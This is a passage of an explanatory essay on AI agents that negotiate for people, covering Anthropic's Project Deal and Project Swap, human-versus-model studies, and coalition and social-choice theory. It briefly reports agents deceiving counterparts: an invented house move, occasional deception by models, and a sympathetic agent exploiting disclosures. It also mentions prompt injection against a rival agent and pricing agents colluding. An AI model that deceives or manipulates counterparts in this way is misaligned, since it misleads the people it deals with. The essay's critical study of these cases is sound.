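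Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time and did not tell the participants which of the four was real. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

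| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

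The price differences are purely value claiming, since the buyer lost whatever an Opus seller gained. The extra deals look more like value creation, because a sale that both sides want leaves both better off. But the agents in a mixed market were competing for the same goods, so Opus agents may have closed some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 2.07 how many more sales there would be if everyone had the stronger model.

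People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 ranked Opus's higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

With so few people, that split is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one, so "did not notice" is a safer summary than "could not tell". It is still worrying, because these participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas someone who uses an agent in ordinary life sees only one price. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be pleased, with no way to tell whether another agent would have got more.

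Some participants had asked for friendly agents and others for aggressive ones, but Anthropic found no significant effect of asking for an aggressive style. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for those prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents did not pay less.

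This seems to contradict the competition, where the prompt mattered a great deal. One difference is that the competition's entrants wrote detailed strategies and tested them over several days, whereas a remark such as "lowball at first" in a short interview may not change much. Project Deal was also small, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic itself cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

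### What a five-minute chat leaves out

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but had not accounted for how much less a second snowboard is worth to someone who already has one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured this kind of error. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. The French technology site Clubic reported that 201 employees took part. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61 per cent of pairs of books.

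Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, where coin tosses would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is less impressive as a basis for trading. Suppose two agents agree on a swap that each predicts its own person will like, and each has an independent 61 per cent chance of being right. Both people gain in 37 per cent of such swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48 per cent, and both lose in 15 per cent. The actual swaps probably went better, because an agent is less likely to be wrong when it rates one book much higher than another for its person. But even if two agents bargain perfectly, a deal that they estimate will benefit both people can still leave those people worse off.

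The researchers concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. This suggests that designers may gain more from asking people questions for another five minutes than from improving the agents' bargaining strategy.

They then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents were instructed to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02, while replacing Haiku with Opus raised it by 0.12. The scale runs from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report.

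Clubic adds that these scores come from Claude's ranking of the books. A higher score therefore shows only that the agent got more of what Claude believed its person wanted. If that belief is right just 61 per cent of the time, the person will see only part of the improvement.

Both experiments also call for caution because Anthropic ran them and sells Opus and Haiku. A finding that the stronger model gets better deals gives customers a reason to pay for it. The participants were Anthropic employees trading cheap goods with colleagues, and in Project Deal, at least, they had volunteered. Agents on both sides ran on Anthropic's models, so the experiments don't show how they would do against a competitor's.

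Still, Project Deal had a strong design, because it assigned the models at random and compared each person's results under one model with their results under the other. The company also published the finding that the people who did worse didn't notice, which is unlikely to help its marketing. Outside research supports the main finding. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, flagship models captured more of the available profit than weaker ones, before subtracting the cost of delay.

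### Models compared with people

A good bargainer should respond to changes in the fallback. Suppose another buyer offers Ana $130 and will collect the bicycle himself. This gives Ana a fallback gain of $30, which raises the Nash price for a sale to Ben with delivery from $147.50 to $162.50. A negotiator who proposes the same price with and without the other buyer is ignoring Ana's better fallback.

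*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that language models made roughly this mistake. It compared people with four of the best models at the time. The negotiations used either ordinary language or numerical offers only, with or without detailed market information. In six scenarios, one side had more power than the other. The people adapted to the situation and to what they could infer about their opponent. The models opened at the extreme end of the range of possible agreements and aimed for a fixed point whether their position was strong or weak. They showed little variety in strategy and occasionally used deception.

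The paper also reports that the models' negotiating ability did not improve as the models got better. This is hard to reconcile with Project Deal unless the two studies measured different things. An agent can get a better price than a weaker agent by holding out longer or finding more interested buyers, without adjusting to its own leverage. Opus raised the price of a lab-grown ruby to $65 because several agents were bidding for it, while Haiku sold the same stone for $35. Timing could also explain the discrepancy. Claims about what language models can't do have tended to become outdated, and a study of four models from 2025 is weak evidence about those that firms are deploying now.

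*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian agents assigned explicit probabilities to what the other players wanted and updated those probabilities after every offer. They captured the most value by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often refused. People and language models captured similar totals, although the models traded more cautiously.

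The success of the Bayesian agents is consistent with the finding that dominance leads to impasses. Asking for a lot is a low-risk way to learn what the other side will accept when a refusal only uses up a turn, but it is risky when a refusal can end the talks. A designer therefore has to know which kind of negotiation the agent will be in before deciding how hard it should push. The comparison measured the totals within each group, so it doesn't show who would win if people and models bargained with each other.

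*PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperform trained MBA students from Yale. The developers were evaluating their own system, and they built its agents specially for negotiation instead of giving a language model a short prompt. Still, the result suggests that the weaknesses in *LLM Rationalis?* are not permanent.

A designer cannot tell from either result whether the machine would be good to deal with. An agent can beat a business student by claiming more of a fixed amount or by finding trades the student missed, and only the second also helps the student. A useful comparison would report both sides' gains and how close each agreement came to the efficient frontier.

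It is also unclear how far results from agents bargaining with each other apply when one side is a person. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the agents' satisfaction ratings with ratings by people and found a correlation of 0.58, so the agents' ratings would account for about a third of the variation in people's. A person may also react differently on learning that a friendly negotiator is a program, as the machine penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments would suggest. Unlike the agents, people get tired, have other things to do, and can't be tricked by a prompt injection.

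### What a representative owes the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, the company wants to know how lawyers serve a client while still respecting a fair outcome. The work concerns what Anthropic calls "negotiating norms" for agents that act for users with conflicting interests. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the norms may turn out quite different.

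The difference between creating and claiming value helps show which norms would be controversial. A tenant's agent loses nothing by looking for a trade that gives the landlord her rent and the tenant his date. A duty to look for such trades before splitting the difference is therefore compatible with complete loyalty, provided that the agent is careful about what it reveals. A duty to accept a moderate share can conflict with loyalty. If the agent could get 70 points for the tenant but settles for 60 because that seems fairer, the tenant loses 10 points to the agent's view of fairness.

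The tenant might still agree to such a norm if it bound the landlord's agent too. People who sometimes buy and sometimes sell gain little if everyone's agent is ruthless, and they save time if agents stop posturing. In Project Swap, the agents that looked out for others gave up 0.02 on average, which hints that restraint sacrifices little. But their owners had not chosen that instruction, and someone who got a worse book so that a stranger could have one might reasonably have wanted to choose it themselves.

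Honesty is the easiest duty to defend. A lawyer may keep a client's limit secret but may not invent facts, and the same rule would suit a machine. Language models don't reliably follow it. In Project Deal, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. This false claim did no harm, but an agent that invents a house move could as easily invent a rival buyer. A duty of honesty would also rule out prompt injection, which gets information by deceiving the other side's agent.

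Warmth is a harder case. "Therapist 2.0" used sympathy to draw out information that it then used against its counterpart. This is only a tactic when the counterpart is a program, but a tenant who tells a kindly assistant about his deadline, without realising that it works for the landlord, has been misled even if everything the assistant said was true. The obvious remedy is for an agent to say at the start that it is a machine and whom it represents.

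Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. In Project Deal the agents never did, and the researchers say that nobody should deploy them that way. A single question to the user would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But an agent that asks about every offer saves its user no time, and the other side can infer from a pause for approval that the price is near the limit. Ben could authorise his agent to settle any deal below $140 and ask him about the rest.

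Another idea under discussion is a signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares it to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative can act only within the authority the client has given. Such a document could also help meet the requirement in safe Pareto improvements that each side's instructions be binding and visible to the other. It would have to show the rules and the limits of the agent's authority but hide the client's reservation price.

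According to Realtid, the researchers behind Project Swap compare AI agents to American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. They suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood the person it represents. Many agents would presumably fail a strict version of that test, given rankings that match on 61 per cent of pairs.

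None of these duties would correct the inequality seen in Project Deal. Two honest agents that follow every rule can still differ in skill, and the better one will usually belong to whoever paid more. Clubic reports, for example, that OpenAI limits its personal agents to subscribers on certain plans. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition, told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who had never been able to afford a negotiator, but could also widen gaps if the best ones go mainly to the wealthy. A marketplace could avoid this by giving both sides the same model, or by acting as an arbiter and proposing a price itself. Disclosure would help less, since a seller who learns that the buyer has a stronger agent still has to bargain with it.

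A company can write norms only for its own agents, so agents that follow different companies' norms may still fail to agree, like the learning agents that chose different composers. In *Who governs the swarm?* (November 2026), Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents could reach anyone able to put it right. Ana can complain to the marketplace if Ben's agent lies to her, but if thousands of buyers' agents drift into a habit that lowers the price of every second-hand bicycle, there may be no single decision to complain about.

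Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the negotiation. Clubic reports that France's competition authority has passed on companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with each other could end up colluding. If two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, their deal is win-win by the definition used so far, because both clients gain and the buyers who will pay those prices take no part in the negotiation.

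## Groups of three or more: the core and the Shapley value

A coalition is a group of parties that act together and share what they produce, such as two sellers' agents that agree to keep prices high. In a two-party negotiation, each party can accept a deal or fall back on its own resources. With three parties, any two can also make a deal that leaves out the third, so a division of the gains has to satisfy pairs as well as individuals.

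### The value of a coalition

Suppose A owns a robot that digs and lays paving, and B and C are gardeners. None of them can take on a job alone. In a day, A and B could make $60, A and C could make $48, and B and C, digging by hand, could make $12. All three together could make $90.

The value of a coalition *S*, written *v*(*S*), is the most its members could make without anyone else. Using a single dollar figure for each coalition assumes that its members can divide the money as they like, which is called transferable utility. If outsiders could help or harm the coalition, modellers often count only what its members can guarantee themselves, much like the security level in a repeated game.

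A division is in the core if no coalition could make more by leaving. If *x*ᵢ is party *i*'s share, the shares must add up to the value of the whole group, and every coalition *S* must satisfy

Σ *x*ᵢ ≥ *v*(*S*), where the sum runs over the members of *S*.

A and B must get at least $60 between them, so C can get at most $30 of the $90. By the same reasoning, B can get at most $42 and A at most $78. Every division within these limits is in the core, provided nobody gets less than zero. An equal split is in the core, and so is giving A $78, B $12 and C nothing, even though C adds $30 to what A and B could make together. The core therefore still leaves a designer a wide choice.

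### Average contributions

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that picks a single division. Imagine that the parties join the job one at a time, and that each receives whatever it adds to the group's value on arrival. A party's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *n* is the number of parties, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *P* is the set of parties that arrive before *i*.

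| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 42 | 48 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 78 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 44 | 26 | 20 |

This division is in the core. Each pair gets more than it could make without the third party: A and B get $70 instead of $60, A and C get $64 instead of $48, and B and C get $46 instead of $12. For two parties who can pay each other, the same averaging gives the Nash solution.

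Shapley proved that only this rule has all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Two parties that would add the same amount to any coalition get the same share.
- A party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the parties take on two separate jobs, each party's share of the combined earnings is the sum of its shares from the two jobs.

Another rule, the nucleolus, is based on each coalition's margin, which is how much more its members get in total than they could make on their own. It makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, A gets $54, B gets $21 and C gets $15. The nucleolus is always in the core unless the core is empty.

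The Shapley value has no such guarantee. Suppose the robot, A, needs only one helper, and B and C are equally good. A makes $60 with either of them or with both, while B and C make nothing without A. The Shapley value gives A $40 and the others $10 each. A and B get $50 between them, so they would do better to drop C and share $60. The only division in the core gives A the whole $60, because each helper would undercut the other until neither earned anything.

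### When no division is stable

Now suppose any two of the three could make $60 and all three together could make $80. To stop A and B from leaving, a division must give them at least $60 between them, and the same is true for the other two pairs. These three requirements add up to $180 and count each person's share twice, so the shares would have to total at least $90. The three have only $80 to divide, so the core is empty.

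Equal shares would give each person $26.67. A and B could leave and take $30 each. C, left with nothing, could offer B $35 to switch, keeping $25. A could then offer C $30, which is more than C would have with B, and the offers could continue forever.

A machine that divides the $80 therefore can't truthfully promise that no two people would do better without the third. It can promise to follow a published rule and not to arrange side deals, and it can point out that all three make $20 more together than any pair. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both give equal shares here, which is a reason to call that division fair but doesn't make it stable.

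To make the three-way agreement stable, someone has to change the game. The three could sign a binding contract before anyone looks for a better offer. A marketplace could charge any pair that leaves a fee of at least $6.67, which is what the pair would gain by leaving. A sponsor could also add $10 when all three take part, so that everyone gets $30. If none of this is possible, the machine can set a deadline, but the outcome may then depend on who makes the last offer.

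### Agents that learn to form teams

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority, so all three have the same Shapley value, and the small party can demand far more than its seats suggest. The core is empty here too, because any two parties can take everything.

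The DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether agents that learn only from their own rewards would end up with shares like these. In their games, each of five agents has a weight, and a team succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least 15. The weights average about 6, so a team typically needs three members. The first successful team shares the reward, and everyone else gets nothing.

They tested two ways of negotiating. In Propose–Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the game either goes to another round or ends with no reward for anyone. In Team Patches, agents move around a grid, form a team by standing on the same coloured patch, and each set the share they demand. The agents trained against each other for 500,000 games and were then tested on sets of weights they had not seen.

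For comparison, the researchers built bots for Propose–Accept. One offered and expected shares in proportion to weight, and another used Shapley values. They put one bot in a group with four learning agents and compared its earnings with those of a learning agent in the same position. The learning agent averaged 20.3 per cent of the reward, the weight-based bot 17.8 per cent and the Shapley-based bot 18.5 per cent. These bots were fairly easy to beat, because each chose its team at random and, when an offer exactly met its standard, accepted it only half the time. The researchers say that a carefully tuned bot might win.

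The learning agents' average shares were close to their Shapley values in both games, although the paper shows this in plots without giving a measure of fit. When some agents were much stronger than others, the match was worse. Strong agents still got more than weak ones, but the shares were more equal than the Shapley values. To find out why, Bachrach and colleagues told the agents everyone's Shapley value. The same pattern appeared, so the agents weren't failing to recognise their own strength. They were trying to earn as much as possible under particular rules, against opponents that were also learning, and this need not lead to the Shapley value.

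The match also holds only for averages over thousands of games. An agent with a Shapley value of 20 per cent might get a third of the reward in three games out of five and nothing in the other two. That may be acceptable for software that plays repeatedly, but someone who negotiates only once could get nothing. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would accept such a system.

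### Language models and shared credit

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents negotiate payments based on their contributions. In the simplest test, one agent loses 1 point if it pulls a lever that lets the other leave through a door and earn 10. Without payments, the first agent has no reason to pull the lever, so neither agent gains anything. If the agent that leaves gives the other 5.5 points, both end up with 4.5, which is their Shapley value. Agents that could only negotiate solved this problem occasionally, while agents that followed the full procedure cooperated and split the gain almost equally.

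However, the formula for the agents' final claims isn't the Shapley value, because it uses each agent's contribution to the full team in place of its contributions to smaller ones. In the first paving example, those contributions are $78, $42 and $30, which add up to $150, but there is only $90 to share. The agents then have to bargain over how much each one gives up, which is the problem the Shapley value was supposed to solve.

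Hua and colleagues also simulated a software company in which agents played roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. They compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On one task, building a body-mass calculator, the technology officer and the programmer each got 25 per cent, but their benchmark contributions were 5 to 12 per cent for the officer and 31 to 47 per cent for the programmer. Rewards on the other task, a painting app, were all within 4 percentage points of the benchmark range.

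Other researchers use Shapley values to train teams of language models. They do this to reinforce the agents whose work helped, so nobody has to accept the shares as fair. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that combines a reward for the team's success, a Shapley-based reward for each agent and a reward for using tools well. SHARP's developers report average improvements of 23.7 per cent over single agents and 14.1 per cent over other multi-agent methods, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

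*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes a similar scheme in which harmful agents can receive negative credit. It also claims that an agent gets almost nothing for duplicating another's work. A duplicate does add almost nothing to a team that already has the original, but the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two, because each joins before the other in half of the possible orders. If two companies' agents do the same job, one company can raise its share from a half to two thirds by adding a second copy of its agent. Programs, unlike people, are easy to copy, so a designer who pays by Shapley value has to check who owns each agent.

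In these schemes the team is fixed. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let agents choose their own groups. They ran 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all much older than today's models. They counted a set of groups as stable if no single agent would prefer to move to another group or work alone. With ordinary prompts, the agents reached a stable arrangement in 41.8 per cent of cases. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4 per cent, and one written for choosing coalitions raised it to 73.2 per cent.

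This kind of stability doesn't stop two agents from leaving together, as A and B did. It also doesn't mean that the groups are good. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently prefers a worse group makes the arrangement more stable, while one that keeps changing its mind makes it less stable.

### Mixed groups and the label "AI"

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied how people treat a supposed machine when they can also choose someone else. In the study, 2,234 people in the United States played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, and the third could join them. The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, but every player was human.

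In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, compared with £0.88 for those labelled as human, a gap of about 18 per cent. The AI-labelled players were included in the final agreement slightly less often, in 83.5 per cent of rounds compared with 88.2 per cent, but about 71 per cent of the gap came from the worse terms they received when they were included. A rule that every agreement must include all parties would therefore not have removed most of the gap.

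Some participants read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people were more generous when a person received the machine's money, so it would be worth testing whether stating explicitly who gets paid has more effect than mentioning delegation in general terms.

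The core of this game is empty because any two players can leave out the third and take all 12 points, yet 58 per cent of the agreements included all three players. The experiment tests reactions to a label, so it can't show how people would respond to a machine's actual behaviour.

Two other experiments used working software. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021) put people and programs in the same groups. The programs followed a fixed strategy, so only the people could adapt. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a multi-party negotiation could use an AI that recommended moves, one that commented on their plans, or one that acted for them. The researchers didn't tell players whether others were using an AI, so they could measure the effect of the help without the reaction to an AI label that Godazgar and colleagues found.

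### Too many coalitions, and too little data

Each added party roughly doubles the number of possible coalitions. Counting single parties and the full group, three parties can form 7 coalitions, 10 can form 1,023, and 20 can form more than a million. A computer can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parties join, but it still needs the value of every coalition in the sample. For a team of language models, finding those values can mean rerunning the task without some of the models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes Shapley sampling as the most principled of the credit-assignment methods it covers, but intractable for teams of the size used in industry.

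When people are involved, coalition values are hard to measure because nobody can repeat the same day with one person missing. B and C may never have worked together without the robot, so the $12 they could make on their own is a guess. If they persuade the machine that they could make $24, A's Shapley value falls from $44 to $40 and each of theirs rises by $2. A, who owns the robot, gains by understating what B and C could make without it, and may have the only good records of what the robot contributes. The parties therefore have reason to misreport coalition values, just as buyers and sellers have reason to misreport their limits.

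### Contribution, need and desert

Even accurate values would not settle what people should get. In the first paving example, A gets the largest share because the others need A's robot. A may have inherited the robot and may spend the day at home, while C works hard and has a family to support. These differences do not affect the Shapley value, which depends only on what each coalition could make.

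A person's contribution also depends on who else is available. If B is the only helper and makes $60 with A, B's Shapley value is $30. When an equally good helper arrives, B's value falls to $10, although B works just as hard. A designer who cares about need can base part of each person's pay on contribution and divide the rest some other way, but a party that loses from this may be better off leaving.

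### Coalitions of machines that leave people out

Software makes it easy to add new helpers. If nine programs can each do B's job as well as B, B's Shapley value falls to about 55 cents, and in the core B gets nothing. Under both rules, this is the correct result because A no longer needs B.

People can also be left out when they are useful. In the example where every pair makes $60, suppose programs represent A and B while C answers messages personally. The programs could agree to take $30 each before C has read an offer, even though including C would produce another $20. The Team Patches game gives some support to this worry. When the researchers moved the agent with the highest weight farther from the patches, its share dropped sharply because the others had time to form a team without it.

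Agents that maximise value per head could exclude people for a different reason. Guo and colleagues assume that the value lost to coordination grows faster than the size of a group. In one of their examples, a pair of agents is worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each. Adding a third with a skill that the others lack reduces the total to 0.07. Coordinating with a person who replies slowly would probably lose more value, so agents that maximise value per head would tend to work with each other.

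Requiring agents to wait for people to respond deals with speed but not with the incentive to leave people out. Giving C a veto over any deal is a stronger protection. A and B then make nothing as a pair, and the core is no longer empty. But the veto also makes C, previously the most vulnerable party, the most powerful. Every division in the core gives C at least $40 of the $80, and the Shapley value gives C $46.67.

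Under a milder rule, any pair that leaves would pay the exit fee to the person left behind. If the fee is at least $6.67, no pair gains by abandoning an equal split, and if a pair leaves anyway, the third person gets some compensation. But the marketplace has to be able to collect the fee, and it needs to know roughly what each pair could make to set the right amount.

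## One machine serving many people: rules from social choice

Three people who share a cleaning robot in their block of flats can't refuse its plan the way they could refuse a deal in a negotiation. The robot has one free afternoon a week, and how it uses that time affects all three. There may be no plan that all of them prefer, and no obvious fallback from which to measure their gains. The robot acts as an arbiter, so its designer has to give it a social choice rule for combining their preferences.

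Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between research that takes an individual's perspective and research that takes a social planner's. The designer of Ben's shopping agent can work from Ben's perspective, but the designer of the shared robot is a planner. Several theorems limit what a planner can achieve.

### Majorities that go in circles

Dana, Emil and Farah rank the three jobs that the robot could do.

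| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | garden | windows | stairs |
| Emil | windows | stairs | garden |
| Farah | stairs | garden | windows |

Two of the three residents prefer the garden to the windows, two prefer the windows to the stairs, and two prefer the stairs to the garden. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's are consistent, so a robot that followed the majority on every pair would have no best job.

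The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the difficulty. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and he set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent. If it puts the garden above the windows and the windows above the stairs, it puts the garden above the stairs.
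- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning that the group adopts every preference of one particular person.

The three residents show how this happens. Any ranking without ties has to overrule at least one of the three majorities. If the robot ranks the garden first, the windows second and the stairs third, it puts the garden above the stairs although only Dana agrees. By the fourth condition, it must do the same whenever Dana prefers the garden to the stairs and the other two disagree.

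Now suppose Dana ranks the garden first, the stairs second and the windows third, while Emil and Farah both put the stairs first. The garden goes above the stairs because Dana alone decides that pair, and the stairs go above the windows because all three people rank them that way. To be consistent, the group ranking must then put the garden above the windows, however Emil and Farah rank those two jobs. So Dana alone decides that pair as well, and repeating the argument shows that she decides every other pair too.

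A designer who doesn't want a dictator has to give up one of the conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, say that the usual choice for a rule based on rankings is to weaken the fourth condition. Many rules then become available, but they give different results. In an example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

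| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count instead | A |
| Ranked pairs | If majorities form a circle, the narrowest one doesn't count | B |

All three rules are respectable, and each option wins under one of them.

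Another option is to give up the first condition, because some questions don't produce circles. Suppose the residents are setting the stairwell temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. A majority will then prefer the middle resident's ideal to any other temperature.

### Reasons to vote dishonestly

Under the Borda count, option C beats B by 25 points to 24. Nine of the voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them pretend to prefer A to C, C falls to 23 points and A rises to 22, so B wins with 24. If all nine do so, A, the option they like least, wins with 29 points.

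Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem applies to every rule, except a dictatorship, that always picks a single winner, allows any ranking, and can produce at least three different winners. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise or whether voters would know enough to exploit them.

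Random choice partly solves this problem. The robot could pick a resident at random each week and do that person's favourite job. Nobody gains by lying, because a resident's answer counts only in the weeks when they are picked, and then it alone decides the job. But under this rule, called random dictatorship, the robot cannot compromise. If the residents had three different favourites and all liked a fourth job almost as much, the robot would never do the fourth job.

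### Adding up utilities

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, but a machine that knows their utilities can take this into account. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), by John Harsanyi, contains the best-known argument for adding utilities up. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

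The last assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must do the same for the group. Only a formula that is linear in everyone's utility meets this requirement for every gamble.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the designer still has to compare one person's gains with another's. It also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption about the group's preferences. If the robot can help either Dana or one other person, and the weighted sum is the same either way, Harsanyi's formula rates helping Dana and tossing a coin equally, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

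The sum also doesn't reflect how the total is divided. Suppose the robot has two possible schedules for the year. One gives Dana and Emil 9 points each and Farah 1, while the other gives each of the three residents 5.

| Rule | Score of (9, 9, 1) | Score of (5, 5, 5) | Schedule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 15 | first |
| Product | 81 | 125 | second |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | second |

The product, which economists call Nash welfare, extends the Nash bargaining solution to a group. Like the two-person version, it needs no common unit of utility, but people must agree on what counts as zero. If everyone's scale starts 2 points lower, the schedules become (11, 11, 3) and (7, 7, 7). Their products are then 363 and 343, so the first schedule wins.

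Bargainers measure their gains from the fallback, which is what they get if they don't agree. For a machine that serves the public, it is often unclear what "no agreement" would mean. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), which derives the product from axioms for a whole society, measures each person's gain from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. This works mathematically, but people can imagine different worst states. A designer might prefer to measure from life without the robot. But then a schedule that left Farah exactly where she started would have a product of zero however much it helped the other two, so it would score no better than switching the robot off.

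### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's formula can fail when people disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the cake's colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

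If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20 points. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each can expect 27 points by their own estimates, so both prefer this plan. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their points can't offer it. Such a robot always gives Alice the cake if her weight is above two thirds, always gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and always splits it in between.

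*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) turns this idea into a method for training agents. To be Pareto-efficient by the principals' own estimates, the machine must evaluate each principal's utility using that principal's beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the machine then observed.

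Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by that principal's probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a second event happens to which they also gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. In the cake example, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, and she gets the whole cake because her weight is above two thirds.

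Desai and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world with two goals, one for each principal. One principal believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the other that the ground was slippery and a move would fail one time in five. When the ground was firm, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards the first principal's. Under the second principal's beliefs, such a run had a probability of only 17 per cent, so the ratio between the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favour. On slippery ground, a single slip reduced the first principal's weight to zero, because that principal had ruled out slips.

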